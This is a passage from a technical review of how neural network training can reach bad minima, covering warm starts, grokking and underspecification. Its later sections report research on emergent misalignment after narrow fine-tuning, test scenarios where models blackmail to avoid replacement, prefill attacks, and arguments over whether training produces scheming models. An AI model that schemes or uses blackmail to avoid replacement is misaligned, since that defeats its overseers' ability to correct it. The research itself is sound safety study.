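Biases of that strength do occur. In the binary base network with 600 MNIST images, the count peaks at 75.0% test accuracy and falls off rapidly on either side, yet gradient descent averages 88.5%, so it regularly finds networks that random sampling would almost never produce. The bias there is toward networks that generalize well, but a different starting point can reverse it. Starting from weights trained on random labels, plain SGD reached about 56% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with every seed, and it would have done so whether such networks made up a tenth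 of the interpolating weights or a vanishingly small fraction.

Starting SGD from a perfect fit does not always lower test accuracy. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from randomly guessed networks that already fitted their 16 training images, test accuracy improved in almost every case and ended up about as high as from an ordinary start. The guessed weights were random apart from having to fit 16 labels, whereas starting weights from random-label training have been trained for a long time on thousands of wrong labels.

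Training can also miss good networks that are common. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports a "high-entropy advantage", meaning that the more common networks generalize better than the ones training finds. The advantage is especially large in tasks where networks fit the training data long before they generalize. The paper compares gradient-based training to cooling a liquid so fast that it gets stuck in a disordered, glassy state. An experimental optimizer based on Wang–Landau sampling eliminated the delay between fitting the data and generalizing.

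## Does ordinary training ever end in a bad minimum?

Training on correct labels can end in a bad minimum, but the severe cases involve unusual settings, specially constructed data or very small datasets. In everyday practice, the best-documented cause is a warm start, continuing to train an old network when new data arrive. This usually lowers test accuracy by a few percentage points. Small networks trained on arithmetic can also stay at a very bad minimum for a long time before leaving it.

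### Large starting weights

Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020), in *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, made a network generalize badly by changing only the scale of its initial first-layer weights. They used plain SGD to train a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, and drew those weights from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With sine activations, raising $\sigma$ lowered test accuracy to chance on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, while training accuracy remained perfect.

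A sine unit outputs $\sin(w\cdot x)$. If $w$ is large, a modest change to the image moves $w\cdot x$ through several cycles, so similar images give unrelated outputs. For units that also have random biases, the average similarity between the hidden layer's outputs on two images $x$ and $x'$ is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\sigma^2\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2}\right).$$

For images a distance of 10 apart, this factor is 0.995 at $\sigma = 0.01$, 0.61 at $\sigma = 0.1$ and about $2\times10^{-22}$ at $\sigma = 1$. At $\sigma = 1$, a gradient step that corrects one image has almost no effect on any other. In the formula for very wide networks, the kernel between a new image and the training images is close to zero, so training barely changes the output on the new image.

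Mehta and colleagues state a similar bound for networks without biases, like the ones they trained. The bound holds for images whose pixel values are all zero or positive, but it can't hold for every pair of inputs, because a sine unit gives $x$ and $-x$ opposite outputs, which stay strongly correlated at any $\sigma$.

With ReLU units, accuracy fell less and the drop leveled off. Rescaling a layer of a ReLU network without biases never changes its predictions, so the harm must come from the loss function. Under cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to each score is the predicted probability, minus 1 for the correct class. When all scores start near zero, every class has a probability of about 0.1, so each cat image pushes the "cat" score up with strength 0.9 and every other score down with strength 0.1. When the scores start out large, the network gives an arbitrary class a probability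 close to 1. A cat image labeled "ship" by the network then pushes "cat" up and only "ship" down, one labeled "truck" pushes "cat" up and only "truck" down, and one labeled correctly has no effect. The gradients from different cat images therefore agree less.

To measure this agreement, they compare the loss gradients $\nabla\ell_i$ of training examples in the same class:

$$\Omega = \frac{\mathbb E_{i\neq j}\bigl[\nabla\ell_i\cdot\nabla\ell_j\bigr]}{\bigl(\mathbb E\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert\bigr)^2}.$$

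The value is 1 if all the gradients are identical and 0 if they are all perpendicular. It fell along with test accuracy as $\sigma$ rose.

The explanation suggests a remedy for each loss. With cross-entropy, one can divide the scores by a number that grows with the scale of the weights, and with squared loss, one can scale up the targets. For sine units, changing the first layer's learning rate did not help. The network memorized the training data over a wide range of rates, and at higher rates it no longer fitted the data.

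The experiments used a common initialization rule for the other layer. On CIFAR-10, that rule would give the first layer a $\sigma$ of about 0.022. The value of 1 is about 45 times as large, so few people would use it by accident. But weights can also grow during training, and Mehta and colleagues suggest that weight decay helps partly by preventing this.

### Adaptive optimizers

Adaptive methods such as AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam give each weight its own step size. They divide its gradient by a running measure of the size of its past gradients, so a weight with small gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients. In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) constructed a problem in which this scaling leads to a bad minimum.

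The problem has two classes, labeled $+1$ and $-1$, and slightly more than half of the examples are positive. The first feature of each example is the label itself, and the next two are always 1. Each example also has private features that equal 1 for that example and 0 for all others. A positive example has one private feature and a negative example has five. A linear model starts from zero weights and minimizes the squared loss.

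Suppose there are 60 positive and 40 negative training examples. At the start, the gradient has size 100 for the label feature, 20 for each constant feature and 1 for each private feature. Gradient descent moves the weights in those proportions, at least at first, and ends at the smallest-norm solution. The adaptive methods cancel the differences in size and keep only the signs, so all the weights end up the same size.

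| | Adaptive methods | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the label feature | 0.25 | 0.966 |
| Weight of each constant feature | 0.25 | 0.013 |
| Weight of a positive example's private feature | 0.25 | 0.008 |
| Weight of a negative example's private feature | −0.25 | −0.012 |
| Score on a new positive example | 0.75 | 0.992 |
| Score on a new negative example | 0.25 | −0.940 |

(The gradient-descent weights come from solving the equations directly, since the paper's closed formula contains a small arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the conclusion.)

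Both solutions fit the training set exactly. With the adaptive weights, a negative training example scores $-0.25 + 0.5 - 5\times0.25 = -1$, the correct value. But a new negative example has private features that did not appear in training, so their weights are zero and the score is $-0.25 + 0.5 = 0.25$. The adaptive solution therefore labels every new example positive, while the gradient descent solution makes no test errors. The adaptive solution's test error is the share of negative examples, which is 40% here and close to one half when the classes are nearly balanced.

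The proof assumes that a solution whose weights are all equally large fits the data exactly, which is an unusual coincidence. But real datasets contain many rare features that predict the label only by chance, so Wilson and colleagues expected some harm in practice. They found much less harm than in the example. On CIFAR-10, the best test error was 7.65% for SGD and 9.60% for RMSProp, the best adaptive method. SGD also had the lowest test loss in a language model trained on *War and Peace*, but RMSProp came close. On one sentence-parsing task, SGD scored 91.24 and Adam 91.11.

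Even the CIFAR-10 gap is not clear evidence of a bad minimum, because by epoch 100 SGD was ahead on the training set as well. The parsing results are closer to the theory. On a second parsing task, Adam had one of the best training curves but the worst result on held-out data. The experiments show that the optimizer can affect generalization slightly, but the extreme failure has appeared only in the constructed example.

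### Warm starts

Companies often receive data in stages and would like to update their existing network instead of training a new one. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2020) trained one network to convergence on half of a dataset and then on all of it, and compared it with a network trained on all the data from fresh random weights. All labels were correct, and both halves came from the same source. The table gives accuracy in percent on held-out images.

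| Dataset and model | Optimizer | Fresh start | Warm start | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SGD | 56.2 | 51.7 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Adam | 78.0 | 74.4 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Adam | 41.4 | 35.0 | 6.4 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | Adam | 93.6 | 93.5 | 0.1 |
| SVHN, fully connected | Adam | 76.7 | 69.4 | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression | SGD | 40.5 | 39.6 | 0.9 |

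Warm-started and freshly initialized ResNets reached similar training accuracy, so the gap appeared only on new images. For logistic regression, warm starting reduced accuracy on new images only slightly. We would expect this if warm starts do harm through directions in weight space that the training data don't constrain, because a linear classifier on raw pixels has few or no such directions.

The table also shows a larger gap between optimizers. From a fresh start on CIFAR-10, SGD did 22 points worse than Adam. Wilson and colleagues found the opposite ranking after tuning each method. Ash and Adams used a fixed learning rate of 0.001 for both, which is very small for SGD without momentum. If those SGD runs fitted their training data, as the description "to convergence" suggests, a badly chosen learning rate did about five times as much harm as the warm start.

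Even a few epochs on the first half of the data made the final network generalize worse. When the images arrived 1,000 at a time, the gap between warm-started networks and those trained from scratch grew as more came in. Weight penalties improved both kinds of network but didn't close the gap. Ash and Adams also tried combinations of batch sizes from 16 to 128 and learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1. Some warm-started networks matched the ones trained from scratch, but they took about as long to train. Their final weights had little correlation with the weights they started from, so they had apparently needed to undo the earlier training to generalize well.

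They trace the problem to unequal gradients. A network that has already fitted half of the images gets almost no gradient from them, so the new half dominates the updates. Their remedy, shrink and perturb, changes every weight once before the next round of training:

$$\theta \leftarrow \lambda\theta + \text{noise}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1.$$

In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no biases or normalization, multiplying every weight by $\lambda$ multiplies every score by $\lambda^L$. The predicted classes stay the same, but the network becomes less confident. For example, with three layers and $\lambda = 0.6$, a lead of 10 for the correct class falls to 2.16. With two classes, the size of the loss gradient with respect to that lead rises from about 0.00005 to 0.10, so the old images affect the weight updates again.

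With $\lambda = 0.6$ and a little noise, a ResNet that received CIFAR-10 in batches of 1,000 images generalized as well as one retrained from scratch for each new batch, and trained much faster. Smaller values of $\lambda$ did better on held-out images. Batch normalization cancels most of the change in scale in a ResNet, so unequal gradients may not be the whole explanation. Shrinking the weights to 0.6 of their size makes each SGD step change their direction 2.8 times as much, which could help by itself.

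### Later work on lost plasticity

Researchers now treat warm-start damage as one form of lost plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) divides lost plasticity into a loss of trainability, where the network can no longer fit new data, and a loss of generalizability, where it fits the data but does worse on unseen examples. Only a loss of generalizability produces a bad minimum, and preserving trainability doesn't necessarily prevent it.

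Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, show the difference in experiments that begin with 10% of the data. Methods that reset inactive units, which mainly aim to keep a network trainable, gave poor test accuracy. Their own method replaces each weight matrix $W$ with the closest matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1:

$$W \leftarrow W\,(W^{\mathsf T}W)^{-1/2}.$$

This keeps much of what the matrix has learned but stops a few directions from dominating. The method beat all the alternatives for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, but not for a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100.

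Other remedies depend on the network too. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) reports that, in a test with half of the data, weight penalties generally made small warm-started networks outperform networks trained from scratch, but didn't help VGG-16. Shrink and perturb worked well on VGG-16 but helped the small networks only marginally. The weight-penalty result for small networks looks better than Ash and Adams's, but Ash and Adams made a stricter comparison by giving the network trained from scratch the same penalty.

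Two studies closed most or all of the gap by raising the learning rate again when new data arrived. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) found that restarting the learning rate almost removed it. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) trained convolutional networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on the full set for another 70. They raised the learning rate for the second stage and also rescaled the weights during training to keep the weight norm from growing. Final test accuracy was then the same whatever the size of the first dataset. Without the rescaling, raising the learning rate was less effective, because each step changes the direction of larger weights less.

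How abruptly tasks change may also matter. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that networks lose less plasticity when tasks change gradually, and suggests blending old and new tasks as a remedy.

Resetting a language model to random weights is a poor remedy. Han and colleagues trained a model with about 100 million parameters on Wikipedia text and then on a mixture that included other web text. Longer training in the first stage led to worse results in the second, but a model reset to random weights did worse still, because the loss of knowledge outweighed the gain in plasticity. Partial resets can avoid this trade-off. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) uses one to grow a model from 32 million to 286 million parameters. It multiplies the inherited weights by 0.4 and adds noise.

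### Grokking as a bad minimum that training leaves

Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) discovered that small transformers learning to fill in tables of arithmetic operations can generalize long after they fit their training data, a delay known as grokking. One network trained on half of the 9,312 possible divisions modulo 97, with each number represented by an unrelated symbol. It fitted the training half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half improved little before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to become almost perfect.

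For most of that time the network was at a bad minimum. It had fitted the training equations but did about as badly as guessing on the rest, although the same network trained on the same data could do far better. The delay was longer with less data. On a task of combining permutations of five objects, with 25% to 30% of the table used for training, removing each additional percentage point of the table from the training data raised the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make that time five to eight times as long.

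Networks trained on $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97 still failed to generalize after 100,000 steps, even with 95% of the table as training data. It isn't clear that they were at a bad minimum in the strict sense, because no run of that network learned the operation. The division example also suggests that 100,000 steps may have been too few.

On the permutation task, weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most other changes to training. But it isn't always necessary, because the million-step division run didn't use it.

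### Does grokking depend on smaller weights?

A common explanation is that a general rule needs smaller weights than a memorized table, so weight decay gradually favors the rule. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) study gradient descent in the limit of tiny steps, and assume that it would converge without weight decay. They prove that training with a small weight decay $\lambda$ then has two phases. Training first follows nearly the same path as it would without weight decay, until the loss stops falling. Then, over times of order $1/\lambda$, it drifts toward solutions with a smaller norm while fitting the data about equally well.

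*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates this with a three-weight version of the earlier two-weight model. Its one training example has inputs $(1,1,1)$ and label 3. Weight decay slowly moves the weights to about $(1,1,1)$, at which the model correctly adds any three numbers. Weight decay helps here because the smallest weights that fit the example are also the correct ones. If the true rule were three times the first number, it would lead to the wrong weights.

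Measurements in real networks broadly agree with this account. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) covers 384 combinations of settings. When a network generalized, its norm was typically 42% of what it had been when the network had just memorized the data. The amount of data and the weight decay mattered more than the size of the network. The paper also concludes that a weight decay below about 1 suppresses generalization however long training lasts. This is too strong, because the paper counts a run as a failure if it hasn't generalized within 150,000 steps, and the original division run generalized after more steps than that without any weight decay.

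*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports final weight norms between 13.1 and 26.7 for runs that generalized and between 35.6 and 150 for runs that only memorized. At epoch 300, the total norms for the two groups still overlapped. The size of the weights along directions that the training loss doesn't affect was a better indicator. A bad initialization can also leave weight along such directions.

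Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, plot loss against the norm of the weights, and the training curve resembles an L while the test curve resembles a U. Large weights can therefore fit the training data while the test loss is still high, much as in the experiments with large starting weights. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks. Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, describe a similar picture for Adam with weight decay, in which memorizing solutions form a shell around a core of generalizing ones.

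However, a network can generalize without moving to smaller weights. Lyle and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 117 and regularly rescaled its weights to their original size. The network generalized quickly and consistently when the learning rate was large enough. They conclude that weight decay helps mainly by making each step larger relative to the weights, which lets the network replace the features it used for memorizing. In a related setup, raising the learning rate to 0.01 after several hundred thousand steps triggered grokking, while raising it to 0.001 did not.

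Larger relative steps weren't always enough. Adding layer normalization to the transformer stopped networks with a fixed weight norm from generalizing, because it made the inputs to the attention layer too large. Weight decay on the normalization's scale parameters solved this. The size of the parameters in particular parts of a network can therefore matter even when the total norm doesn't need to fall.

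### Grokking and volume

Fan and colleagues found that the basin shrinks during grokking. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which generalizing solutions fill far more of weight space than memorizing ones. These findings can both be true, because many small basins can have a larger total volume than a few big ones.

If generalizing solutions are so common, the delay needs another explanation. Chan and colleagues attribute it to how little the weights move after memorization. In a one-layer transformer that learned $x^2 + y$ modulo 67, the distance the weights moved in 20 epochs fell from about 1 to 0.01 during the first 100 epochs, and to about 0.0001 by epoch 10,000. To restart the movement, they randomly exchanged about 1% of the weights within each layer whenever the weights' path became nearly straight. This substantially shortened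 the delay, and large random noise had a similar effect.

Exchanging weights within a layer doesn't change their norm, so these results are further evidence that the disturbance itself can help. They don't show that every disturbance leads to a good minimum, because exchanging too many weights made training unstable and the experiment covers only one small arithmetic task.

### How large is the harm?

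The table compares the harm in ordinary training with the harm from two deliberately produced bad minima from earlier sections. Accuracies are percentages of held-out images classified correctly, and gaps are in percentage points.

| Cause | Accuracy | Comparison network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison set, SVHN | 28.2 | 97.1 | 68.9 |
| Random-label start with plain SGD, CIFAR-10 | 56.0 | 84.8 | 28.8 |
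| Warm start with Adam, CIFAR-10 | 74.4 | 78.0 | 3.6 |
| RMSProp instead of SGD, CIFAR-10 | 90.4 | 92.4 | 2.0 |

Sine networks with very large starting weights and transformers in the memorizing phase of grokking can do as badly as chance, so extreme failure doesn't require wrong labels. But the first case requires an unusual network and unusually large starting weights, and the second is most extreme on small arithmetic tables. For image networks with normal starting weights and tuned learning rates, the documented losses are closer to those in the last two rows.

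With large starting weights, warm starts and grokking alike, the network fits its training data while its weights are large or its gradients are small, and later steps then change its features very little. Larger steps relative to the weights repaired the damage from warm starts and ended the delay in grokking, just as momentum let networks recover from a random-label start. Larger steps did not fix the sine networks, whose hidden units respond to nearly every image as if it were unrelated to every other. The adaptive-optimizer example differs because training moves the weights freely but gives rare features as much influence as the one that predicts the label.

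## What does fitting the training data leave undecided?

Two networks can give the same outputs on every training example but different outputs on other inputs, depending on their architecture, starting weights and training procedure. Researchers recognize a bad global minimum by its errors on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. This test can miss differences between networks that appear only on other kinds of input, and recent studies have found many such differences in large language models.

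### What follows from a perfect fit

The experiments with poison sets and random-label starts each produced pairs of networks that fit the same training set but had very different test accuracies. So knowing that a network fits its training set is not enough to predict its answers to new inputs. However, independent runs with the same architecture and training procedure may still agree on most new inputs.

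A held-out test narrows the possibilities further. Two classifiers agree wherever both are right, so if their error rates on a source are $e_1$ and $e_2$, they disagree on at most a fraction $e_1+e_2$ of its examples. Two networks with 99% accuracy can disagree on at most 2% of the examples.

The limit is much weaker for rare kinds of input. If one kind makes up a share $q$ of the source, a network with an overall error rate $e$ can get up to

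$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{e}{q}\right)$$

of that kind wrong. With an error rate of 1%, this is 5% of a kind that makes up a fifth of the source, but all of a kind that makes up a hundredth. For inputs that never occur in the source, the test gives no limit at all.

### Equal test scores, different behavior

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. This matters when the models behave differently on data from other sources. The paper distinguishes underspecification from structural failure, in which a model must rely on a misleading cue in the data to get the best possible test score. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around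 suspicious lesions. Retraining would reproduce that fault every time. In an underspecified problem, a model without the fault would score just as well, and whether training produces such a model depends on chance.

D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits both $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$. Infections peak at about 30% of the population with the first pair of values and 4.5% with the second. When they fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the initial value of $D$.

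They found the same problem in image networks when they trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between runs. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Pixelation lowered average accuracy by 56 points, though, so the seed accounts for only a small part of the drop.

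The seed mattered far more in a study of grammar. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) started with BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out pairs, and two runs gave the same answer on an average of 93.1% of the pairs.

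McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs where a common shortcut fails. The shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. In every case in the table, the first sentence does not imply the second. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Difference between the sentences | Lowest accuracy (%) | Highest (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
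| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| Relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 |
| Conjunction | 12 | 72 | 45 |
| Passive | 0 | 4 | 1 |

One run therefore always judged that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", while another was right about two thirds of the time on such pairs. But the models tended to use the shortcut, since every mean accuracy is below 50%, and all 100 failed on passives. The data, the architecture and the earlier training consistently led to some mistakes, while others depended on the seed.

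McCoy and colleagues suspected that the loss has many minima that training is equally likely to reach. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work that supports this, which found that the runs that did relatively well on these sentences lay in a different basin from the runs that used the shortcut.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the test with five BERT models trained from scratch with different seeds, fine-tuning each one 20 times. The seed used in the original training also affected the results. They also fine-tuned the models to rate how similar two sentences are, and checked whether the ratings linked occupations to women or men. The correlation between a model's associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while the test scores stayed between 0.87 and 0.90, so choosing the model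 with the best test score would have done little to avoid the stereotype.

Some of the variation between runs comes from the limited size of the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. For the smaller model, test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across runs, but the estimated standard deviation over the whole source of test examples was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. The larger model's runs did differ on new examples from the same source, so a larger held-out test set could identify the better ones. No amount of held-out MNLI data could have identified the runs that relied less on the shortcut.

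### Earlier training in large language models

The random seed might matter less in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared how models trained with different seeds predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Their predictions became similar early in training and then diverged sharply. The predictions of larger models slowly converged again, while those of smaller models never did. But the paper measured agreement on ordinary text, where we would expect the training data to constrain a model most.

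On less ordinary inputs, even a large model can change its behavior abruptly while its loss looks stable. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested saved checkpoints of OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. In one test, the prompt contains arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by a problem whose answer is 8. A model that continues the pattern answers 4 instead. Accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, although performance on standard benchmarks stayed steady. A single training step changed almost nothing, and averaging the weights of several checkpoints reduced the swings but did not eliminate them.

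These checkpoints are hard to tell apart by the usual measures, though they are not two fits to one training set, because they had not seen exactly the same data. Such differences can survive later training. Wen, Wu and colleagues picked one checkpoint that did well on their tests and one that did badly, and gave both the same further training. After training on mathematics, the first scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the second scored 29.8%. After general training with some safety examples, the first resisted 53% of attacks in which someone else writes the opening words of the model's answer, and the second resisted 21%.

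Researchers can also choose earlier training to steer what a model learns from ambiguous data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on different documents. One set attributed certain cheese preferences to a taste for affordable things, and the other attributed them to a liking for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, which expressed those preferences. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability documents favored cheaper art, transport and fashion, and the other took more pro-American positions on political questions. The fine-tuning data fit either value, and the earlier documents determined which one the model adopted. The design resembles a random-label start, where two networks also receive the same final training after different earlier training.

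It is less clear how well this works beyond such a small example. Li and colleagues also used the method to discourage models from harmful acts such as blackmail in scenarios where they faced replacement. The rate of these acts fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. However, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) finds that models generalize inconsistently to rules that the fine-tuning examples left out. The benefit shrank when the earlier documents described those rules without demonstrating them. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AI had effects close to the topic of those documents, but these tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. Earlier training can evidently determine which of two interpretations of the same data a model learns, but enough further training may erase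 this effect.

How a model generalizes also depends on what it already represents. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took relations that models knew and replaced the answers with arbitrary labels. For example, they replaced each city's continent with an animal assigned to that continent, fine-tuned models on some of the cities without explaining the rule, and tested them on the others. Across eleven models and 70 relations, the models generalized better when a linear readout could recover the original relation from their internal activity before fine-tuning. The association remained after controlling for how accurately a model knew the relation.

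### Narrow and broad misalignment after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is a problem of underspecification, because a model could also fit the fine-tuning data by learning to write insecure code and changing in no other way. Ordinary training often produces the model that gives harmful answers more broadly.

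The change to the weights can be very small. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with rank-1 adapters on nine layers of a 14-billion-parameter model. Each adapter adds only the product of a column vector and a row vector to a weight matrix. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters.

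A 2026 study by Soligo and others compared the narrow and broad solutions. According to *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), the broad solution was more stable and needed a smaller change to the weights, measured by its norm. A penalty on drifting from the original model could keep the misalignment narrow, but the misalignment became broad after a little more training without the penalty. These results would make sense if gradient descent tends to find a fit close to its starting weights, as it does in linear regression.

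Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) looked for the narrow solution without adding a penalty. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised the rate after lowering it. No run was clearly better aligned than another with the same or higher training loss. The researchers couldn't tell whether the runs had reached one minimum or several equally misaligned ones. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned its answer would be afterwards, which again suggests that earlier training shapes the result.

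Kaczér and colleagues tested five changes to fine-tuning that might keep the misalignment from spreading. One adds a penalty to the loss,

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta,\theta_0),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predictions on the fine-tuning data have moved from those of the original model $\theta_0$. Another mixes in safe answers to general questions, equal to 5% of the fine-tuning data. To choose them, they looked for answers that an aligned model found much more probable than deliberately misaligned models did, and left out refusals. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, followed by the percentage on held-out questions from the fine-tuning domain. Each figure comes from one run of a 7-billion-parameter model.

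| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary fine-tuning | With penalty | With selected safe data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 0.3 / 52.8 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 0.8 / 21.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 / 51.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 1.5 / 52.4 |
| Security advice | 26.3 / 16.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

With the safe data, the model learned the harmful task as well as before, but almost none of the harm spread. The penalty is a less clean comparison because it also weakened the harmful behavior within the domain. It held back unrelated learning too. On an arithmetic task that swapped the meanings of the usual symbols, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while fine-tuning with the penalty stayed at 0% or 1%.

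The safe data work somewhat like a poison set, since adding them leads training to a different solution for the same main data. But the poison set spoils training on SVHN that would otherwise generalize well, whereas the safe data confine the harm that ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice would spread. Poison images also come from the same source as the training set, so the damage shows up in an ordinary held-out test. The broadly and narrowly misaligned models give almost the same share of harmful answers to held-out medical questions, so this kind of test does not separate them as it separates bad global minima from good ones.

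Models don't always learn the broad solution, even without a countermeasure. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two models became broadly misaligned with both seeds, and three more did with just one. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before broad misalignment appeared, so stopping early usually avoided it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that misalignment mostly grew as training loss fell. The two findings are compatible if the loss keeps falling after the task is nearly learned.

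The choice of data may explain why some studies find the effect much more reliably than others. In the table above, insecure code led to far fewer misaligned answers on unrelated questions than the three kinds of advice. The starting checkpoint also matters. When Wen, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned successive OLMo3 checkpoints on the same insecure code, some became more misaligned and others slightly safer. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that the results are sensitive to superficial features of the data. Differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the reason for the broad generalization as an open question.

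### Counting arguments about AI goals

The gap between fitting the training data and behaving well elsewhere is also central to a dispute about future AI systems. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether training might produce a schemer, a model that performs well in training partly as a strategy for gaining power later. He estimates a probability of about 25% that a goal-directed model somewhat more capable than humans, trained with methods like those used in 2023, would be a schemer.

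One of Carlsmith's reasons is a counting argument. A model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward in training. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because good behavior in training would serve all of them. So among the possible models that do well, schemers outnumber non-schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. In a looser version, the conclusion is only that we should assign substantial probability to schemers unless we have a reason to think training avoids them. Carlsmith finds the looser version more persuasive, though he calls it "not especially principled".

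Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks always overfit, because a network that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything outside its training set. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, which have 19,999 possible answers. A function chosen uniformly at random from all those that fit the training problems would get about one in 20,000 of the remaining problems right, but the real network generalized.

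Belrose and Pope cite the poisoned networks of Huang and colleagues to rule out the explanation that networks can't represent the bad functions. In their view, the mistake is relying on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when nothing favors one over another. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives every event a probability of one half. Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a model has a separate slot for its goal that training could fill in many ways, and argue that goals are descriptions of patterns in behavior. They put the probability of spontaneous scheming at 0.1% or less.

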